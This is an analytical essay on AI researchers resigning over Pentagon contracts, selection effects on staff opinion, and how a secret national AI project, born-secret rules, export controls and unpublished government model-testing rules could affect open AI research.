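Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) is the fullest account of an attempt to change the company from inside. He sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal with contract language and ways to oversee military use. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who, according to Turner, did nothing with it before Google signed. He also says senior managers had insisted Google would not sign. Turner thinks he may have made the Pentagon hesitate, but offers little evidence.

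Hassabis and DeepMind signed a public pledge in 2018 not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Hassabis maintains that Google's principles have not changed. Turner replies that this cannot be true, because Hassabis co-wrote the post removing the ban on weapons. Hassabis could answer that a contract for lawful uses is not a contract for autonomous weapons, but the pledge also covered "support" for such weapons, and it is hard to see how Google could rule that out.

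René Mayrhofer, who directed security for Google's Android system, resigned in June over the same contract. He was also angry that Google had abandoned its climate goals, according to Business Today's *Management has lost its moral compass* (2026). In October two more DeepMind researchers explained their resignations to the BBC, which Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes. Andreas Kirsch thought Google's oversight was too weak for military and classified settings. Sofia Liguori objected to Google's direction itself, including its work for the Israeli military. Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) reports that she had stopped working the day after the April announcement, using sick leave and holiday.

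Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, resigned in March over its agreement with the Pentagon. She accepted that AI has an important role in national security, but said OpenAI had not thought hard enough about surveillance of Americans without a judge's approval and weapons that kill without a human's authorisation. OpenAI replied that its agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. It had already tightened the wording on surveillance after a public outcry, so critics changed the contract a little but did not stop it.

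Google told the BBC that its public-sector contracts go through a consistent review process and comply with its AI principles, and that it protects employees who raise concerns. This does not address Kirsch's complaint that Google could neither see nor veto what the Pentagon did with its models.

### Fewer objectors or fewer objections?

One DeepMind employee told the BBC that many people who had joined for the company's original mission could leave, and that people early in their careers could replace them. If that happens, opinion at DeepMind will shift even if no individual changes their mind.

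Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 object to military work. If 100 of the objectors resign, the share who object falls from 20% to about 11% of the remaining 900. If the laboratory then hires 100 people who knew about its military contracts when they applied, and only five of them object, the share falls to 10.5%.

If instead nobody leaves but 100 of the 200 objectors decide that military work is acceptable, the share of objectors falls to 10%. A yearly survey of the staff would give almost the same result in both cases. But the 100 who left in the first case still object, and may be raising the share of objectors at another laboratory or a university, whereas in the second case the field as a whole has become more willing to work for the military.

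Employees who hide their objections out of fear could produce the same figures. Liguori says that her contract forbids her to criticise Google for the rest of her life and that her colleagues fear retaliation. If 100 of the 200 objectors hide their views because they doubt that a survey is anonymous, the survey will again find 10%. Someone would have to question the same people every year, including those who leave, to tell these cases apart. Nobody seems to have done this at an AI company.

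Some people have probably changed their minds. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave engineers in Europe and America a new reason to think that democracies need good weapons. But the selection effect occurs even without such an event, as long as people keep joining and leaving.

Protests at universities can be forgotten quickly because the students change every few years. In 1986 about 150 people demonstrated against military research at MIT, and most students seemed to ignore them, according to The Harvard Crimson's *150 Protest Military Research at MIT*. In 2019 the Air Force paid $15 million to start an AI centre on MIT's main campus, where Air Force personnel work alongside faculty and students. MIT's vice-president for research called this a service to the nation. The centre doesn't necessarily break the 1969 policy, which allowed research that stopped short of operational weapons.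 *The Pentagon's Quest for Academic Intelligence* (Klare, 2023) found no sign of a serious debate about such centres on any campus, though Klare, a critic of military research, wanted one.

In spring 2024, MIT students set up a protest camp and demanded an end to research for Israel's defence ministry. *Some Notes on Recent Protests at MIT* (The Tech, 2024) compares this protest with those of 1969. Both times the students were reacting to a particular war. Military research can apparently seem normal on a campus for decades and then become controversial again within months.

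### Agreeing to work that nobody can describe

Draper's engineers knew they were building guidance systems for nuclear missiles, and those who disliked the work could ask to move to Apollo. An AI researcher at a frontier company has a harder choice, because the public and the military may use the same model. A researcher who improves the model's planning can't know whether it will be used to plan deliveries or airstrikes.

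Researchers sometimes didn't know what the military wanted their work for, even when the contracts were open. In 1969 and 1970, Stanford students collected descriptions of about 100 Pentagon contracts at the university. The professors described fundamental questions in science, while the Pentagon's managers described a narrower set of military applications for the same work. Because these contracts were open, the students could compare the two descriptions.

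Google's staff could argue about Maven in 2018 because they found out what it did. Under a classified contract, employees without clearances can't check what their managers tell them. They can trust the company, leave it, or oppose all its classified work. The employees who wrote to Google's management in 2026 opposed all of it, arguing that only refusing every classified workload could guarantee that Google would not become associated with harm.

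Demanding that a company refuse all classified work is blunt, since some of that work must be harmless. But staff who can't see individual projects can't object to them one at a time. Some will probably resign over uses that never happen, while others will stay and contribute to uses they would have refused. A company could reduce both mistakes by telling staff which broad kinds of military task it accepts, and by letting a reviewer with security clearance whom they trust confirm it.

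Secrecy can also weaken an objector's arguments. Supporters of SDI told critics that they could not judge the programme because so much of it was classified. That was a fair reply to doubts about a particular laser, but not to the physicists' more general argument that the Soviet Union could build countermeasures, which 83% of those in the random poll accepted.

### Why the work usually moves

None of these refusals ended a military project that the government still wanted. MIT's protesters delayed one proposal and got the laboratory transferred to a new owner. As far as outsiders can tell, Google's employees kept the company out of weapons work for less than seven years. Stanford's faculty did end secret research on their campus, because they had the authority to ban it without anyone else's agreement.

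Objectors can stop a project only if every capable supplier refuses to work on it. Four frontier companies had Pentagon contracts in July 2025. Suppose the staff of each had an even chance of making their company refuse, and that they acted independently. All four would then refuse only one time in 16. In practice, staff at different companies encourage each other, which makes a joint refusal more likely, but each refusal also makes the work more valuable to the remaining companies. The day after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI announced a classified agreement, and Google signed its own in April.

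Turner thought a few people could still have made a difference. He believed Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers resigned, but might listen if ten who were hard to replace were ready to leave. He put most of his hope in Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons and publicly supported Anthropic in court. Turner doesn't think Dean used his influence to stop Google's own contract.

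Dean left in August 2026 to start a company with three senior colleagues. Turner welcomed his departure but acknowledged that no public information connects the move with the Pentagon. Dean may have had other reasons, since Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that other top researchers had gone to competing laboratories and that Google's newest model was months late. If he had threatened in April to leave over the contract, Google would have had to weigh the Pentagon's business against losing one of its most valuable people.

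## What would a secret national AI project do to open AI research?

Employees who object to their company's military contracts can usually move to a competitor. They would have fewer places to go if the American government combined the leading companies' research into one national project, as several people have proposed or predicted since 2024. There is no public evidence that one exists. But the government already has some of the legal powers needed to keep such a project secret, and in 2026 it used a related power against frontier models.

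### The proposals

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay called *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work people can. He expected the leading companies to join more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred of their best researchers to move to a secure site. He thought companies could not protect their methods from Chinese spies on their own.

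The idea reached Congress that November. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. All 12 members of the commission, which advises Congress, approved the report. They wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with companies that build AI and data centres, and to give AI equipment a "DX rating", the Pentagon's highest priority, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before any others.

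The recommendation does not mention secrecy, and the commissioners may have invoked the Manhattan Project mainly to suggest money and urgency. But the DX rating could slow open research even if the project published everything. A university that ordered AI chips might have to wait until the manufacturer had supplied the project.

Some later versions are scenarios, such as *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, and colleagues. In it, China moves its best AI researchers into one secure zone beside a nuclear power station, while a leading American company keeps its best models for its own use and works more and more closely with the government. The scenario illustrates its authors' forecast but is not evidence for it.

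### Would rivals allow it?

The best-known objection is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that China would respond if the United States were building something that could give America lasting dominance. China could steal the technology, hack the project or even bomb its data centres, which are too big to hide. They expect a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each state holds back from seeking dominance because it knows its rivals would sabotage the attempt.

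Critics at RAND and elsewhere doubted that a state could tell when a rival was close enough to success to justify an attack, or that an attack would set the rival back for long. The objection also applies to private companies. If Chinese leaders feared American AI enough to sabotage the government's data centres, they would have nearly as much reason to sabotage OpenAI's.

Researchers at Forethought, a British research group, worried instead that a single project would give too much power to whoever controlled it. Companies now limit each other's power by competing. But a single project could slow down for safety without losing to a domestic competitor.

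The threat of sabotage could harm open researchers even if no sabotage took place. A government that expected spies and saboteurs would want to vet everyone who came near the project, including academics who only wanted to use its computers.

### The Genesis Mission and the "Super Intelligence Force"

Some people call the Genesis Mission an AI Manhattan Project, partly because the comparison appears in President Trump's November 2025 order launching it. The order directs the Department of Energy to link its supercomputers with the government's scientific data and train AI models for research in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and new materials. The department publicly named 24 companies that had agreed to take part. It also runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so some of the work is probably classified. But the stated aim is to speed up science in general, and open researchers could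 benefit if they can use the data and computers.

Outsiders know less about the "Super Intelligence Force". The Washington Examiner reported in October 2026 that Trump had announced this AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Given Clayton's role, it will presumably handle classified material, but there is no public evidence that it is building models.

### Could AI research be "born secret"?

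The strictest precedent for a secret AI project is the "born secret" rule for nuclear weapons, which applies even to people who have never worked for the government. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think courts would treat a similar rule for AI research as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication. American courts presume such bans are unconstitutional, so the government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. It failed to meet that standard in 1971, when it tried to stop *The New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

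Only one court has directly considered the born-secret rule. In 1979 a federal judge blocked a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article that used unclassified sources to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published the same information, so no higher court ruled on it. To block an AI paper, the government would have to persuade a judge that it could lead to a disaster that had never happened, whereas everyone agreed that hydrogen bombs were destructive. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the legal obstacles.

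The government may find it easier to control a model's weights than papers about how to train it. In the 1990s, the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish an encryption program. Courts treated its source code as speech because people can read it, but did not extend this protection to object code, which is written for machines. Mark and Scher compare training methods to source code and weights to object code. The Bernstein case doesn't bind other courts, so this is an informed guess about how they would rule.

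A born-secret rule could discourage researchers even if the courts later struck it down. After Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946, many scientists could not tell which findings they were allowed to publish, and some feared that publishing anything might break the law.

### Open by default

The 1985 directive NSDD-189 keeps federally funded fundamental research open unless an official classifies it. Donovan (2026), in *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem*, notes that two of the biggest funders, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, have no officials with the power to classify new information as Secret or Top Secret. They can refer it to another agency, but Donovan, who used to work on research security at the White House, has heard that this almost never happens. A university paper on AI is therefore in little danger of classification unless the Pentagon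 or the Department of Energy paid for the work. But a president could cancel the directive without asking Congress.

Export rules can affect research that nobody has classified. US law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen, even inside the country, as an export to that person's country. A professor in Boston could need a licence to explain a controlled method to a Chinese student. The rules exempt research that scientists intend to publish, as long as they have not accepted restrictions on it. But a university that let a secret national project withhold some of the university's results could lose the exemption for that work, even if none of it was classified, and might then have to keep some foreign students away from it.

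### The restrictions of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models (Lee, 2026, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*). The Brennan Center (2026) describes this as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Americans lost access too, perhaps because Anthropic could not check every user's citizenship. The legal journal Lawfare reported that the models returned on July 1.

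OpenAI confirmed on June 26 that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. It did not want this to become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* mentions the suspicion that officials were less worried about Fable than they claimed and were punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. That is possible, but the limits on GPT-5.6 make it less likely, because OpenAI had agreed to the Pentagon's terms.

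These restrictions applied to models, not papers, but they still affected open research. For 19 days, people outside the companies could not repeat an experiment on Fable 5. A permanent ban on foreign users would be far worse, since it would prevent most of the world's researchers from checking American claims about American models.

China has reportedly restricted AI researchers' travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The officials feared that travellers might reveal secrets, or that the Americans might detain them and use them as bargaining chips. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Yet DeepSeek kept publishing its models and papers, so foreigners could still use its results even if they could not meet its researchers.

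Governments that restrict researchers may also lose them. Donovan's example is Qian Xuesen, who helped found NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In the 1950s the American government detained and deported him because it suspected him of supporting the Chinese Communist Party, and he then built up China's missile and space programmes.

### Do autonomous weapons threaten open research?

Simmons-Edler and colleagues expected AI-powered weapons to bring limits on publication and travel. They reasoned that officials who aren't sure how much a discovery matters in war will restrict too much, to be safe. They also thought governments would extend existing controls on AI chips to software and algorithms.

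Some of this has happened. The June restrictions extended controls from chips to the use of a model, and the reports from China describe limits on travel. But no government is publicly known to have stopped an AI researcher from publishing a paper because of autonomous weapons. The June order concerned cybersecurity, and Chinese officials seem to have worried mainly about leaks. The general prediction that governments will restrict AI as it becomes more useful to armed forces and spies looks sound, but there is much less evidence that autonomous weapons are the reason.

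Simmons-Edler and colleagues want universities and companies to declare their military funding, keep military and civilian staff and computers apart, and let students decide whether to do classified work. These measures would be useful whatever the reason for the restrictions. They also warn that the laws of war are unclear about when a data centre or laboratory that serves both civilians and the military becomes a lawful target. A national project that rented space in commercial data centres would add to that uncertainty.

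*When Failures Travel*, a 2026 paper, argues for more caution in open research itself. It claims that armed forces can learn from published failures, such as abandoned datasets and known weaknesses, as well as from the successful models that most discussion of military AI concerns. The paper describes its analysis as preliminary. The Pentagon's funding calls offer some support for the argument, since officials often picked a known weakness in a method and offered money to fix it.

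But researchers who hid failures would also hurt civilian users, much as the silence of IBM and the NSA hurt the designers of the FEAL cipher. A military laboratory can run its own tests, but a hospital that buys an AI system usually can't afford to. Researchers would do better to publish all failures except the few that clearly help someone build a weapon.

### Safety tests that outsiders cannot see

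Some of the clearest recent examples of government secrecy about AI concern safety rather than weapons. On June 2, 2026, Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for testing frontier models. In August a White House official said the system was complete but didn't say what it contained (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). The White House planned to share the details only with participating companies (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)). AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants. The government is asking companies to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. The rules were still unpublished in September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026)).

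People disagree about how voluntary this is. Just Security notes that the order creates no licensing system, and that the administration could not lawfully create one unless an act of Congress authorized it. But the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the rules are voluntary only in name, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion in June. Anthropic had just lost access to its own market for 19 days, so other companies would take a risk by declining.

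Semafor reported the complaint that governments don't use secret tests to approve drugs or cars. Its columnist replied that the government had little to hide yet, because it was only starting to work out how to test AI models. The government also has a good reason to hide the test questions, since a company that knew them could train its model to pass, but that doesn't justify hiding which models the rules cover or what happens when one fails. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that smaller AI laboratories also objected to the secrecy. They may one day have to meet rules that only their biggest competitors have seen.

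CAISSI, the small government division that assesses the safety of new AI models, has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It is part of the Commerce Department, but its staff now also report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). This harms open research more directly than the unpublished rules do, because outside safety researchers could have built on the division's results. CAISSI is a civilian body, and an agency can stop publishing without classifying anything.

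### Could secure sites protect openness elsewhere?

A secret project might help open research if it kept the most dangerous work in a few guarded places. Donovan similarly argues that officials should classify what is truly sensitive and leave the rest alone, because it makes no sense to want research to be both open and out of China's reach. When the rules are vague, university administrators tend to choose the most cautious option, and researchers who dislike it can leave.

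Partial protection is also expensive. Donovan cites JASON's estimate that security could add $1 million to $3 million a year to the cost of a university research programme, roughly doubling it. If a university had to protect ten such programmes because nobody could say which one was sensitive, it might pay an extra $20 million a year. If officials identified the sensitive one and moved it to a government laboratory, the other nine could carry on as before.

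The history of nuclear physics gives some reason to think open research could continue alongside a secret project. After the Second World War, the US government kept weapons design at Los Alamos and a few other sites, while particle physicists generally published their work. It could separate the two fairly clearly because few academics needed to know how to build a bomb. Secret and open work would be much harder to separate in AI, because so many methods have both military and civilian uses.

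Nuclear officials also let researchers study new methods of enriching uranium openly until a method showed a "reasonable potential" to produce useful amounts of enriched uranium. AI officials could similarly leave a method open until it gave models some specified dangerous ability. But they would then take work away from researchers just as it became most interesting, and other people might already have the code.

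Secure sites protect open research only if officials limit their controls to those sites. University staff have told Donovan that the Department of Energy and other agencies now treat almost all basic research as potentially risky. If that is right, these agencies have extended their controls well beyond the secure sites.

Secrecy can also cause problems inside a project. Richard Feynman, a physicist at Los Alamos, recalled that staff enriching uranium at Oak Ridge did not know enough physics to avoid a serious accident. He and others had to persuade officials to let them explain it to the staff. A secret AI project could make the same mistake if it kept its safety researchers from seeing how other teams trained the models.

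### How AI differs from the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project took many of its scientists from universities, but a national AI project would probably take most of its researchers from companies, which would harm open research less. Universities would suffer more if the companies then hired academics to replace the staff they lost.

The wartime government was also more flexible about nationality. Enrico Fermi, an Italian citizen, worked on the first reactor while he was legally an enemy alien. A modern project that followed the normal clearance rules would exclude many of the best AI researchers in America. Some might move to universities and publish more, but others would leave the country. Whether the project drains open research or adds to it therefore depends partly on how many exceptions it makes to those rules.

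The Manhattan Project made enriched uranium and plutonium in its own factories and had no civilian customers to displace, but an AI project would need chips that civilian customers also buy. The four biggest American technology companies spent about $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, mostly data centres, while the whole Manhattan Project cost roughly $30 billion in today's money. Epoch AI, a research group, calculated in 2025 that a project taking the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project did at its peak could spend about $120 billion a year. The government would then be a very large customer, but not the only one. Universities would probably feel little effect if the project bought extra capacity, and a severe one if it used a DX rating to have its orders filled first.

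A secret AI project could withhold only what it discovered after it began. When American physicists began withholding papers in 1940, the discovery of fission was public, but nobody had built a reactor. By contrast, researchers anywhere can now download capable AI models and read how to train similar ones.

Outsiders might soon rediscover many of the project's small improvements. But some methods may help only when a developer uses 100,000 chips, and a university with 500 could not discover such a method or confirm a rumour about it. Other companies could do both, unless the project had taken their chips or staff. So the harm from withholding results depends on who has the computing power as well as on what people already know.

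The Manhattan Project also produced a weapon that the government could not use secretly. Within a week of bombing Hiroshima, the government published the Smyth Report, an official history that showed scientists which parts of the work they could discuss. An AI project could use its models for years without any such public event, so officials would have no obvious date to start releasing the research.
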